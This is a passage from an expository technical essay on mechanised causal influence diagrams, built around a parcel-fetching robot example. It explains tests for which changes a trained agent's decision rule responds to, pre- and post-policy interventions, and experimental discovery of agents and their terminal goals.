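If the robot instead sees only a camera image S, which shows the correct square 80% of the time, L is unknown again, so the path L̂ → L → U is open. The camera's mechanism Ŝ also passes the test, through the path Ŝ → S ← L → U, which is open because the robot knows the value of the collider S.

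| Mechanism | Robot sees nothing | Robot sees the parcel | Robot sees a camera image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing of the parcel (L̃) | arrow | no arrow | arrow |
| Reliability of the camera (S̃) | not in model | not in model | arrow |
| Ice (X̃) | arrow | arrow | arrow |
| Scoring rule (Ũ) | arrow | arrow | arrow |
| Designer's payoff (W̃) | no arrow | no arrow | no arrow |

The camera case can be checked with numbers. If q = 0.9 and the image shows the parcel on the left, the chance that it is really on the right is

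(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

so the robot should ignore the image and steer right. If q = 0.6, the same image leaves only a 27% chance that the parcel is on the right, and the robot should follow the camera. Moving the parcel from 0.9 to 0.6 didn't affect the blind robot's rule, but it does change the rule of a robot with a mediocre camera. Improving the camera has a similar effect. With q still at 0.9 and an accuracy of 95%, an image of the parcel on the left is worth following.

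### What the test guarantees

Koller and Milch proved two theorems about when one decision's rule is relevant to another decision. If the first decision fails the s-reachability test, its rule is irrelevant whatever probabilities and payoffs go with the graph. If it passes, its rule is relevant for at least one choice of probabilities and payoffs. An s-reachable decision may still make no difference in a particular model, because the numbers can cancel out, but no test that uses only the graph could do better. Kenton and colleagues noticed that the proof didn't require the variables to be decisions, and extended both results to variables that aren't.

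So a missing arrow is a guarantee, but an arrow shows only that the successor's rule could respond to some change in the mechanism.

The guarantee assumes that the successor would choose well after every possible observation, including ones that never occur. Hammond and colleagues also give a test for agents that only play a best response, and so may do anything in situations with probability zero. Under this test, Ṽ also gets an arrow to the successor's decision rule if V̂ is d-connected to something the successor observes. For the robot that sees the parcel, this restores the arrow from L̃. A robot that would steer the wrong way on seeing the parcel on the left loses no points if the parcel is always on the right, but loses points if it is sometimes on the left. The more inclusive test seems safer for a trained successor, since training does little to correct its behaviour in situations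 it never meets.

Kenton and colleagues' Algorithm 3 applies the original dummy-parent test to a whole influence diagram. It first gives each variable a mechanism and a functional edge. Then, for each decision, it tests every other variable and draws an arrow for each one that passes. It also labels some of the arrows as *terminal edges*, which mark what an agent pursues for its own sake. Koller and Milch found that the time needed to test every variable against one decision grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

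### Adding the predecessor's decision

So far the designer has been outside the model, changing q at will. We can include the designer by replacing L with a decision A, the square in which the designer puts the parcel. The designer gains 1 for each parcel the robot fetches and 0.2 for using the cheaper shelf on the left. This payoff W depends on A and X.

Suppose first that the robot doesn't see where the parcel is. The path Â → A → U is open, so the designer's rule has an arrow into the robot's. The path D̂ → D → X → W is also open, so the robot's rule has an arrow into the designer's, and the two arrows form a cycle. If the robot steers right, the designer gets 0.75 by putting the parcel on the right and 0.45 by putting it on the left. If the robot steers left, the designer gets 0.25 by putting it on the right and 0.95 by putting it on the left. The designer therefore does best to put the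 parcel on the side the robot steers towards, and the robot does best to steer towards the side where the designer puts it. It is consistent for both to choose right or for both to choose left, and the graph alone doesn't determine which will occur.

If the robot does see the parcel, A becomes one of the variables it observes, and the arrow from the designer's rule to the robot's disappears because the robot can see where the parcel is. The arrow from the robot's rule to the designer's remains because the designer still has to know how the robot will react, so the later agent's rule influences the earlier agent's. The modeller can work out the robot's rule first ("steer towards the parcel") and then the designer's, which is to put the parcel on the left for 0.95.

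The successor's best rule can be independent of the predecessor's even when the successor can't see the predecessor's action. In an example from Koller and Milch, Alice wants an ocean view and is thinking of poisoning her neighbour Bob's tree. Bob can't tell whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Whether a sick tree survives the winter doesn't depend on how it became sick. So Bob's best rule doesn't depend on Alice's, although hers depends on his.

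Seeing the action is not always enough either. The hiring system from the first example sees whether an applicant went to university, but its best rule still depends on which workers go. The worker's education depends on temperament, which also affects the firm's payoff, so there is a path from the dummy parent into education, back up to temperament and down to the payoff. Education is a collider on this path, and the path is open because the system observes education. The worker's rule also depends on the system's, since a degree is worth the trouble only if it helps the worker get the job, so the two rules form a cycle. In general, a successor that sees what its predecessor did but not what the predecessor knew needs the predecessor's decision rule to work out the reason for the action.

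The test can also leave out a payoff that a predecessor cares about. In the blind robot example, the designer who wants the robot near the charging point on the right has two payoffs, one for where the robot ends up and one for the saving on the shelf. If these are drawn as separate nodes, the choice of square has an object-level path only to the saving, so the test excludes the other payoff and gives no arrow from the robot's rule to the designer's. Yet moving the parcel made the robot change direction, which lowered this designer's payoff by 0.5.

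That loss reaches the designer's payoff through Ã → D̃ → D → X. Kenton and colleagues discuss a graph with the same structure. They consider the mechanised graph accurate, but their assumptions don't allow an agent to exploit such a route, because each agent takes the other rules as given when it chooses its own. They leave open which agents would learn to exploit it. A predecessor that acts first, and knows that its successor will adapt, has a strong incentive to exploit it. The arrows into the successor's rule are still correct, but the predecessor can't rely on the arrows into its own rule to work out what to consider.

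### Responses that pass through another mechanism

A mechanism edge represents a direct response, one that occurs when a single mechanism changes and all the others stay fixed. A successor's rule can also respond indirectly. Kenton and colleagues give the example of *actor-critic*, a common design for learning systems. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward.

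The mechanism of the state has no arrow into the actor's rule, because the actor is trained only to get a high rating from the critic. It does have an arrow into the critic's rule, because the critic is trained to predict the reward, and the critic's rule has an arrow into the actor's. If the world starts to respond differently to actions, the critic's ratings change, and so does the actor's behaviour. A modeller checking whether a successor's rule can respond to some change should therefore look for a directed path through the mechanisms, not only a single arrow.

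The actor and critic together are trying to influence both the state and the reward. Kenton and colleagues credit Paul Christiano with pointing out how easily an analysis can miss this. If the modeller draws the critic as the only agent, which looks reasonable, the usual methods imply that the system isn't trying to influence either.

### Mechanisms that no agent chooses

The paths so far have run through decision rules. Hammond and colleagues allow mechanism edges only into decision rules, and Algorithm 3 draws only these. Kenton and colleagues' broader definition allows any mechanism to respond to any other. Their main example of why this matters is a system that recommends content to a user.

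Researchers have worried that such systems push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict and so easier to get clicks from. As a remedy, *Agent Incentives* proposed rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions come from a model of the user's original opinions, so the system should gain nothing by changing those opinions.

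In the influence diagram, H₁ is the user's original opinion and M is the model of it. The system sees M and recommends D. The predicted clicks U depend on M and D. The recommendation also affects H₂, the user's later opinion, but H₂ has no arrow into U. Running the test on H₂ gives the path Ĥ₂ → H₂ ← H₁ → M → U and another that starts Ĥ₂ → H₂ ← D. Both are blocked because H₂ is an unobserved collider on each. The way recommendations change people's opinions therefore appears irrelevant to the system's policy, and *Agent Incentives* judged the design safe on this basis.

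Whether that is right depends on where the click predictor came from. Developers often fit such a predictor to records of past users. Suppose sensational videos made those users more extreme, and they clicked more as a result. The predictor would learn from the records to expect more clicks after a sensational video, and a system rewarded for predicted clicks would recommend more sensational videos. If the videos hadn't changed anyone's opinions, the predictor would have learned something else and the system would have made different recommendations.

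In the mechanised graph, this adds an arrow from H̃₂, the way users respond to recommendations, to Ũ, the way predicted clicks depend on the model and the recommendation. Together with the arrow from Ũ to the system's decision rule, it makes the path

H̃₂ → Ũ → D̃

so the system's policy does respond to how people are influenced. No agent in the diagram chooses Ũ, and the object-level graph is the same with or without the new arrow.

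*Agent Incentives* was probably written with another reading in mind, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If developers predict clicks without using people's reactions to earlier recommendations, H̃₂ has no arrow into Ũ and the original verdict stands. So the same influence diagram can support a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", depending on how it is read. Dawid gives a general warning against switching interpretations of a graph without noticing, and here the switch has practical consequences.

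Kenton and colleagues go further and interpret the path as goal-directed influence on the user. This follows from their definition of an agent as something that adapts to changes in the effects of its actions, which someone who wants evidence of planning might not accept. But whether or not the influence counts as goal-directed, the remedy was meant to make the system's recommendations independent of how people's opinions shift, and it fails to do that with a predictor fitted to past behaviour.

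They conclude that a modeller can trust incentives read off an unmechanised graph only when no mechanism outside the decision rules has an incoming arrow. The dummy-parent test can't check this condition, because it detects only arrows into decision rules. The modeller has to work out how each of the remaining mechanisms got its value. Physical mechanisms, such as those governing ice and gravity, are rarely a problem. A component fitted to data needs more care, because it can depend on whatever produced the data, including people's reactions to earlier versions of the same system. It also responds to changes only when somebody refits it. If users become harder to influence this year but the predictor is still fitted to last year's records, the recommender will keep using a policy suited to last year's users.

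## Deciding which changes the successor can respond to

The arrow from the placing of the parcel to the robot's decision rule shows that the rule can respond when the designer moves the parcel, but not that it responds to every move. A robot that is still learning when the parcel moves will learn to steer left, while one that has permanently stopped learning will keep steering right. The graph is the same in both cases, so the modeller also has to work out whether the successor can find out about a change in time to adapt.

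### Pre-policy and post-policy interventions

Hammond and colleagues call an intervention *pre-policy* if the agents know about it when they choose their policies, and *post-policy* if it comes after they have chosen, so they can't adapt. To predict the effect of a pre-policy intervention, the modeller changes the model and then works out which policies the agents will choose. For a post-policy intervention, the modeller reverses these steps.

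In a mechanised graph, a pre-policy intervention is a *mechanism intervention*, which sets a mechanism variable. A post-policy intervention is an *object-level intervention*, which changes an ordinary variable and leaves its mechanism alone. The do-operator can express both. In the corridor, setting Ũ to q = 0.1 changes the robot's decision rule through the arrow Ũ → D̃, so the robot steers left. Replacing the distribution of U directly leaves the rule unchanged, because no arrow runs from U to D̃, so the robot keeps steering right. A fixed-policy model treats every intervention as post-policy.

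Hammond and colleagues point out that the difference lies in what the agents know when they choose, although the names suggest that it lies in the order of moves. In their hiring example, a job adds 5 to a worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. In one *equilibrium* (a set of policies that are all best responses to one another), every worker gets a degree and the hiring system hires only graduates.

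Suppose a lottery replaces the workers' own choice and sends half of them to university at random before the system hires anyone. If the firm knows about the lottery when it sets up the system, a degree carries no information and the system should hire everyone. The average worker gets 5 − 0.75 = 4.25, the figure Hammond and colleagues calculate. If the firm doesn't know, the system still hires only graduates. Lottery winners get 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 on average and losers get nothing, so the overall average is 1.75.

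A post-policy answer also depends on which equilibrium the agents had reached. If someone secretly forces every worker to attend university, the average worker gets 3.5 from a system that has settled on hiring graduates, but −1.5 from one that has settled on rejecting them. Both rules are possible because the firm loses nothing by rejecting graduates when there are none.

### One trial or every trial

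A robot that learns from experience isn't told about changes. Kenton and colleagues express the same distinction in terms of the long series of trials that gives mechanism variables their meaning. A mechanism intervention changes the corridor on every trial, so the robot can learn over the whole series. An object-level intervention changes only one trial, after the robot's behaviour has stopped changing. The robot can't adapt to that change because it learns only from earlier trials.

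They also show how to derive a mechanised graph from such a series. Their example is a *bandit* algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms, X, and receives a reward, U. The derivation starts with two rounds, X¹ → U¹ and X² → U².

1. Give each variable a mechanism. X̃¹ and X̃² are the algorithm's policies in the two rounds, and Ũ¹ and Ũ² are the arms' payout rates. By round two the algorithm has learned something, so X̃² gets arrows from X¹ and U¹, the arm it tried and the reward it received.
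2. *Marginalise* X¹ and U¹, which means removing them from the graph but keeping any influence that passed through them. The path Ũ¹ → U¹ → X̃² becomes a single arrow, Ũ¹ → X̃².
3. Merge X̃¹ with X̃² to make X̃, and Ũ¹ with Ũ² to make Ũ. The arrow from the previous step becomes Ũ → X̃.

The final graph is X → U with a mechanism above each variable and an arrow from the payout rates to the policy. Step 1 breaks the rule against arrows from object-level variables into mechanisms, but step 2 removes those arrows. A mechanism edge therefore summarises learning from results that the final graph leaves out.

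In the merged graph, observing X̃ means observing the round-two policy, after the learning, and intervening on Ũ means setting the payout rates in both rounds. If someone changes the rates in round two only, the policy for that round can't reflect the change, because Ũ² has no arrow into X̃². The merged graph has to represent that change as an object-level intervention on U.

Two rounds are enough to produce the arrow, but the robot can still learn the wrong rule. Suppose it knows that the parcel is on one side nine times in ten, but not which side, and it checks one square before settling on a rule. It will pick the wrong side one time in ten. This is why Kenton and colleagues measure a mechanism's value only after learning has converged, which strictly speaking takes infinitely many trials.

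Many real changes fall between those that affect every trial and those that affect only a single late trial. For example, the designer might move the parcel permanently at trial 5,000. A robot that is still learning will behave at first as the post-policy calculation predicts, and later as the pre-policy calculation predicts. For the designer who wants the robot near its charging point, the move is worth 0.95 per trial until the robot adapts and 0.45 per trial afterwards, so whether it looks good may depend on whether the designer evaluates it over a week or a year.

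### How likely the successor is to find out

The designer may not know whether the robot will learn of the move before it settles its policy. If v is the probability that it does, the move is worth

(1 − v) × 0.95 + v × 0.45 = 0.95 − 0.5v

Leaving the parcel alone is worth 0.75, so the move is better only if v is below 0.4. The same formula works for a gradual response if v stands for the share of trials after the robot has adapted. Over 1,000 trials, the move is worth 0.475 per trial if the robot needs 50 trials to adapt and 0.8 if it needs 700.

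A designer who gains 1 for each parcel instead gets 0.5 + 0.4v from the move, compared with 0.7 for not moving. Moving is better only if v is above 0.5, so it makes sense for this designer to tell the robot about v. The designer who cares about the charging point would rather the robot didn't find out. Cutting v from 0.6 to 0.2 would be worth at most 0.1 per trial to that designer, because it raises the best available payoff from 0.75, for leaving the parcel alone, to 0.85, for moving it.

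The quantity v is easy to confuse with how strongly the robot believes the parcel has moved. A robot that is 60% sure the parcel has moved puts the chance of finding it on the right at 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. It therefore steers left every time, and the move is worth 0.45. Setting v = 0.6 in the formula would wrongly give 0.65. A robot that is only 30% sure steers right every time, so the move is worth the full 0.95.

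### Agents that see different changes

When there are several agents, some may learn of a change that others don't. Hammond and colleagues' definitions cover changes that all the agents can adapt to and changes that none of them can. Mishra and colleagues extend this by giving each agent its own set of visible interventions, which can be any subset of the changes. They build these interventions from four primitive kinds:

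| Primitive intervention | Example in the corridor |
|---|---|
| Change how an object-level variable gets its value | Put the parcel on the left for one trial |
| Change a mechanism variable | Keep the parcel mostly on the left, or fix the robot's rule at "steer right" |
| Add an object-level variable | Install a camera |
| Remove an object-level variable | Take the camera away |

Mishra and colleagues prove that this list is sound and complete. Soundness means that every primitive is a genuine causal intervention, and completeness means that a modeller can build any causal intervention out of these four kinds of primitive. They prove completeness by adding every variable of the new game, removing every variable of the old one, and then giving each decision its new rationality relation. The resulting list of steps may be long and not very informative.

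Under this scheme, who can adapt to a change no longer depends on whether the change is made to an object-level variable or to its mechanism. If all workers become hard-working, a modeller can represent this as a change to temperament itself or to its mechanism, and the firm can adapt to either as long as it knows about the change. Object-level changes can also alter the arrows between mechanisms. If everyone knows that all workers have to go to university, the workers' decision rule no longer matters to the hiring system, and the arrow between their rules disappears. The modeller therefore has to redraw the arrows between mechanisms after each such change.

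Mishra and colleagues describe a job market in which the worker has another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, and the firm has a new hiring quota that the worker doesn't know about. They give no numbers for this case, so suppose the other offer is worth 3.5 to a worker whom the firm rejects, and the quota lowers the firm's payoff from each hire by 2.

Their second theorem concerns the order of the calculation. Whichever changes each agent can see, there is an ordered list of primitive interventions that passes through the exact version of the game visible to each agent. Some steps undo earlier ones. In this example the steps are:

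1. Add the other offer. One equilibrium is for hard workers to go to university, for lazy ones not to, and for the system to hire only graduates. A hard worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 by going, which beats 3.5, but a lazy one would get only 5 − 2 = 3. Record the worker's rule.
2. Remove the offer and add the quota. Hiring an average applicant is now worth 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and rejecting one is worth −0.5. One equilibrium is for no worker to go to university and for the system to reject everyone. Record the system's rule.
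3. Put the offer back, so that both changes are in force, and combine the two recorded rules.

| Payoff | Each side knows only its own change | Both sides know both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard worker | 2.5 | 4 |
| Lazy worker | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Firm, average per applicant | −0.5 | 0.5 |

With the secrets in place, hard workers pay for a degree and the system rejects them. If both sides knew everything, hard workers getting degrees and the system hiring them would be an equilibrium, because a hard worker is still worth 3 − 2 = 1 to the firm.

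The published algorithm puts each agent's rule into the model as soon as it finds that rule. Followed literally, this would reveal the worker's secret to the hiring system. The system would respond to a rule that makes sense only because of the other offer, and it would hire the graduates after all. Keeping the recorded rules out of the model until the last step avoids this.

The procedure also assumes that each agent expects the others to be playing the game it sees. Mishra and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this matters. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, serve one year each if both stay silent and two years each if both betray. If only one betrays, that one goes free and the other serves five years. Someone then changes the rules so that both go free if both stay silent, but tells only Alice. In the game she sees, mutual silence and mutual betrayal are both equilibria,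 so Mishra and colleagues suppose that she picks one of the two actions at random. Bob still betrays. The expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5, even though the rule change only made one outcome better.

But if Alice knew that nobody had told Bob, she would expect him to betray her and would betray him too, so the total would stay at 4. A predecessor with several successors therefore needs to know what each one has learned and what it believes the others know.

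### What counts as the successor

Whether a successor adapts can also depend on what the modeller includes in it. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat already on the wall will keep switching it on when the room gets cold, but if the thermostat's designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent by their definition only when its creation process is included. They apply the same reasoning to most systems trained by reinforcement learning. A trained policy is usually frozen, so it wouldn't adapt if its actions began to have different effects, but retraining it under the new conditions would produce a different policy.

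Kenton and colleagues argue that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, though they accept that including this process can be inconvenient. They therefore treat the training process of an expert game-playing policy as the agent, rather than the policy itself, which may seem odd. For a predecessor, which of the two is called an agent matters less than when training last took place and what it covered. A change is pre-policy if the training environment includes it, and a later change is post-policy until someone retrains the system. If a company retrains its robot every month on recent data, a change in the corridor can remain post-policy for up to a month, and v depends on whether the next retraining comes before the trials that matter.

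The choice of variables can change which object is identified as the decision. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a blueprint B determines a thermometer T, which determines whether the reading is correct, C. A designer who learns that people will use a different temperature scale will change the blueprint. So an arrow runs from C̃ to B̃, and the blueprint is the decision. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, a change of scale still leads to a different thermometer. The arrow then runs from C̃ to T̃, which makes the thermometer look like the decision.

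Both graphs are correct, because T̃ has a different meaning in each. When the blueprint is in the model, T̃ is the way a blueprint becomes a thermometer. When it isn't, T̃ is the distribution of thermometers that the designer and factory produce. Similarly, a modeller who leaves out the training process and draws an arrow into the robot's rule is describing the robot and its trainer together. The arrow would be wrong for a deployed robot that will never train again.

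### Reacting without a new policy

A frozen robot can still react to a change that it observes. Suppose a sign N in the corridor shows which square the parcel is in, and the robot has learned in training to steer towards that square. The graph then needs an ordinary observation arrow, N → D, but no arrow into D̃ from the placing of the parcel. A modeller who leaves out the sign could easily mistake the robot's reaction for a new policy.

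The frozen robot and a robot that can choose its policy again behave identically until the meaning of the observation changes. Suppose a wiring fault makes the sign always point to the wrong square. The frozen robot still follows the sign, so it succeeds only when it slips, one time in four. The other robot, if it learns of the fault, will choose a policy of steering away from where the sign points and succeed three times in four.

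The distinction depends partly on how much history the model contains. Even a learning robot follows a kind of fixed procedure, which takes everything that happened on earlier trials and returns an action. In the bandit derivation, the policy for round two depended on the results of round one much as an action depends on an observation. If the model includes all the earlier trials, the modeller can treat the learning procedure as one large fixed policy with many observations. If the model includes only one trial, anything the robot learned before it has to enter through a mechanism edge. The single-trial model is usually more practical, because the full history may include millions of trials and the modeller may not know the learning procedure in enough detail.

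### Intervening before or after a system settles

People who model physical systems face a similar choice about order. Dash's *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models* (2003) compared two ways of predicting where a system will settle after someone manipulates it. One is to manipulate a model of how the system changes over time and then find its new resting state. The other is to build a causal model of the original resting state and apply the do-operator to that. Dash proved that the two methods can give different predictions, and returned to the subject in *Restructuring Dynamic Causal Systems in Equilibrium* (2005).

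*Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) gives the equations for one example, a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6 litres a minute flow in and the drain lets out 0.2 litres a minute for each centimetre of depth. The water rises until the outflow matches the inflow, at 30 centimetres. In this resting state, the tap determines the outflow, the outflow determines the pressure, and the pressure determines the depth. Depth comes last in this causal order, so a hard intervention on it should leave the outflow at 6 litres a minute. But if somebody bails out water to hold the depth at 15 centimetres, the pressure halves and only 3 litres a minute go down the drain.

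The mistake comes from pairing the depth with the wrong equation. Bailing overrides the equation for the balance between inflow and outflow, which determines how the water level changes. But in the causal order of the resting state, the depth is paired with the equation that links it to pressure, so the do-operator replaces that equation instead. Blom and colleagues give the equations their own nodes, so a modeller can specify which equation an intervention changes.

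For a successor, settling means learning or design. A post-policy intervention moves the parcel after the robot has settled on a rule, and a pre-policy intervention moves it before. The analogy with the bathtub is imperfect, because the water is certain to respond to the bailing, whereas a robot's policy may be frozen. Either order can therefore be correct for a successor, but it is a mistake to use its already settled behaviour to predict the effect of a change that it will have time to learn about.

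How much time is enough depends on the period the model covers. Dash found that the bathtub has four correct equilibrium graphs, depending on the timescale, and recovered each from simulated data by varying the time step. Similarly, a model of a robot that is retrained monthly should include the arrow Ũ → D̃ if it covers a year, but not if it covers one afternoon.

In some systems the order makes no difference. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) proves this for a class of linear time-series models, whether the intervention gives a variable a constant push or pulls it towards a chosen value. *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (2026) finds that in systems with fast and slow parts, the result depends on which part someone changes. Setting a slow variable moves the point where the fast ones settle but doesn't alter how they affect one another. Holding a fast variable fixed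 removes part of the feedback, which can stabilise or destabilise the remaining system.

If the robot learns quickly and the parcel rarely moves, the parcel's position is like a slow variable, and the robot should settle on a new rule after each move. Fixing one successor's policy while another learns from it is more like holding a fast variable still. The second successor may then settle when it previously couldn't, or fail to settle when it previously did. For example, in Dash's model of a gas under a piston, fixing the force on the bottom of the piston breaks the only feedback loop, and the system no longer has a resting state. If a change similarly keeps a successor's learning from settling, there is no settled policy for the pre-policy calculation to return.

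## Testing by experiment whether the successor's rule responds

The dummy-parent test finds the arrows into a successor's decision rule only if the modeller already knows which variables are decisions and which are utilities. With a trained successor, the modeller may be wrong about both. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, instead infer the decisions and utilities by intervening on a system and recording what responds. They present these experiments as a way to check that an influence diagram accurately models a training setup.

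### Adaptation as the mark of an agent

The experiments are based on Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The definition builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that agents are moved by reasons. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a purpose-made plug would, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

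A system can score well without being an agent. A robot whose steering has jammed to the right fetches the parcel 70% of the time, as often as one that has learned to steer right. We can tell them apart only by changing something, such as the parcel's location.

Definitions that consider only actual behaviour have trouble with such cases. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed that an agent is a system whose behaviour has a shorter description once we know its objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition may count the rock as an agent. They also point out that a single choice between left and right already has a very short description, so knowing the objective can't shorten it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* adds that any variable counts as an agent if its utility can be constant, because every rule is then optimal. Describing the jammed robot as an agent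 with constant utility produces no false predictions, but no informative ones either. The paper therefore defines a *non-trivial agent* as one whose decision rule differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

Adaptation also distinguishes what a system is trying to do from its side effects. Suppose the robot's wheels wear down the floor. The robot would steer differently if the parcel moved, but not if a harder floor stopped the wear, so it isn't trying to wear down the floor.

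### Leave-one-out discovery

The experimenter first has to choose the variables. Kenton and colleagues advise that it should be clear how to measure and set each one, including each mechanism. They also say that a variable's values should cover every possible outcome without overlapping, and that no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. For example, "the robot is on the left" and "the robot is on the right" can't be separate variables, because nobody could set both to "yes".

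The corridor has six variables, and two settings of each are enough to find all the arrows:

| Variable | Settings |
|---|---|
| D, the direction the robot steers on one trial | right, left |
| X, where it ends up on that trial | right, left |
| U, its score on that trial | 1, 0 |
| D̃, its decision rule | "steer right", "steer left" |
| X̃, how steering affects position | p = 0.75, p = 0.25 |
| Ũ, the placing of the parcel | q = 0.9, q = 0.1 |

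To find out whether there is an arrow from a variable W to a variable V, the experimenter does the following:

1. Set the other four variables to some combination of values.
2. Set W to each of its two values in turn, and record the distribution of V each time.
3. If the distributions differ, draw the arrow W → V and stop.
4. If they are the same, try another combination in step 1. If no combination shows a difference, leave out the arrow.

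Fixing all the other variables ensures that any response is direct. It also breaks every loop, so the method works even when the mechanisms form loops. Kenton and colleagues call this *leave-one-out* discovery, because the experimenter sets every variable except V. The method is correct, which follows directly from what an arrow in a causal graph means.

To test for the arrow Ũ → D̃, the experimenter fixes p at 0.75 and trains the robot once with q = 0.9 and once with q = 0.1. The robot learns to steer right in one case and left in the other, so the arrow exists. To test for an arrow in the opposite direction, the experimenter forces the robot to follow each rule and checks where the parcel tends to be. The parcel tends to be in the same place whichever rule the robot follows, so there is no arrow. There is no arrow D → U either, because once the experimenter fixes where the robot ends up,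 the direction it steered doesn't affect its score.

These are the rules the robot learns in the four possible combinations of p and q:

| | Parcel mostly right (q = 0.9) | Parcel mostly left (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot mostly goes where it steers (p = 0.75) | steer right | steer left |
| Robot mostly goes the other way (p = 0.25) | steer left | steer right |

Every step along a row or down a column changes the rule, so both X̃ and Ũ have arrows into D̃.

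### How much work this takes

Six variables make 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs. For each pair, the other four variables have 2⁴ = 16 combinations of settings, so the experimenter needs at most 30 × 16 = 480 comparisons. In the corridor, each of the seven arrows shows up in the first combination tried, which takes 7 comparisons. Showing that the other 23 pairs have no arrow takes all 16 combinations for each pair, or 23 × 16 = 368 of the 375 total comparisons.

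Many comparisons can share data. Each experiment sets five variables and measures the sixth, so 6 × 2⁵ = 192 experiments are enough for all the comparisons. Of these, 32 measure the robot's decision rule, and each could require training the robot again. But D, X and U describe a single trial, so setting them can't affect the rule. An experimenter who relies on this needs only the four training runs in the table.

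The number of comparisons rises steeply with the number of variables. With N variables and two settings each, the maximum is N(N − 1) × 2ᴺ⁻². The corridor with a camera has ten variables (the parcel's position, the image, D, X and U, each with a mechanism), so it needs up to 90 × 256 = 23,040 comparisons. The published procedure goes through each pair of variables and the combinations of the other variables' settings, which double with each extra variable. In the comments on a forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, but this is correct only for the number of pairs. Faster discovery methods exist, though they usually need stronger assumptions.

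Kenton also suggested merging variables when testing them separately would be too demanding. He expected that merging would rarely hide the presence of an agent, but could change the number of agents and which variables count as decisions. He had no results to support this.

The choice of settings also affects which arrows the experiment finds. If the experimenter had tried only q = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the robot would have learned the same rule both times, whether p was 0.75 or 0.25, and the arrow Ũ → D̃ would be missing. An arrow found by experiment shows that the rule responds to some change, but a missing arrow may mean only that nobody tried the right change. The dummy-parent test is more reliable when it finds no arrow than when it finds one, so a modeller who can run both tests can use each to check the other.

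### Separating ends from means

The robot responds to both the ice and the parcel, but it responds to the ice only because the ice affects its chance of reaching the parcel. To show this by experiment, Kenton and colleagues use *structural mechanism interventions*, which set a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level parents.

In the corridor, setting q = 0.5 is an intervention of this kind on U, because the robot is then equally likely to find the parcel in either square. Similarly, setting p = 0.5 makes the robot's final position independent of the direction it steers. Both are mechanism interventions, so the robot can adapt to them.

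A mechanism edge W̃ → Ṽ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- Ṽ still responds to W̃ after the experimenter has cut W's children off from W. This shows that W matters for its own sake and not for what it leads to.
- Ṽ stops responding to W̃ once the experimenter has cut V's children off from V. This shows that V was responding because of its effects.

The edge from the parcel's placement, Ũ → D̃, meets both conditions. U has no children, so there is nothing to cut, and the robot still responds when the parcel moves. D has one child, X. Setting p = 0.5 cuts X off from D, so steering no longer affects where the robot ends up, and the robot has no reason to change its rule when the parcel moves.

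The edge from the ice, X̃ → D̃, is not terminal. X's only child is U, which the experimenter can cut off from X by setting q to 0.5. The robot then succeeds half the time whichever way it steers and whatever the value of p, so it stops responding to the ice.

A robot that had come to value the right-hand square itself would give a different result. With q still at 0.5, it would steer right when p = 0.75 and left when p = 0.25, because it would be trying to end up on the right in both cases. The edge from the ice would then be terminal. A designer could use this experiment to test whether a robot trained to fetch parcels had come to value the place where it usually found them.

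The condition on V's children keeps passive components from counting as agents. In the recommender example, the click predictor's mechanism Ũ responded to how people react to recommendations. But predicted clicks have no children in that diagram, so there is nothing to cut off. Ũ therefore still responds, and the edge into it is not terminal.

### From terminal edges to agents

Leave-one-out discovery and the checks for terminal edges together make up Kenton and colleagues' Algorithm 1, whose output is a mechanised graph with its terminal edges marked. Algorithm 2 then labels the object-level variables:

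- A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism.
- It is a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism.
- It is a chance variable if neither is true.
- Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects their mechanisms, whichever way the edges point.

The corridor has one terminal edge, Ũ → D̃. Algorithm 2 therefore labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance variable, and assigns D and U to one agent. The result is the same influence diagram the designer would have drawn from the start, but derived from experiments. In a purely physical chain of causes, no mechanism responds to any other, so Algorithm 2 finds no agents and returns an ordinary causal graph.

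This step loses some information, such as the click predictor's response to how people react. Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithm 3 recovers the mechanised graph only under certain conditions, including that every mechanism with an incoming edge also has an incoming terminal edge. To predict how a successor will respond, a predecessor should therefore keep the mechanised graph and treat the labels as a summary.

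### When the labels are guaranteed to be right

Theorem 1 in *Discovering Agents* gives conditions under which Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 returns the true diagram of a causal game. There are five assumptions:

1. If we link every decision to the utilities of its agent that it can affect, the decisions and utilities fall into separate groups. Each group belongs to a single agent, includes everything that agent has, and contains at least one decision and one utility.
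2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation it could face.
3. Each agent has a fixed order of preference among equally good decision rules.
4. Terminal edges enter only the mechanisms of decisions.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents through any deterministic function, or set it to any constant if it has no parents.

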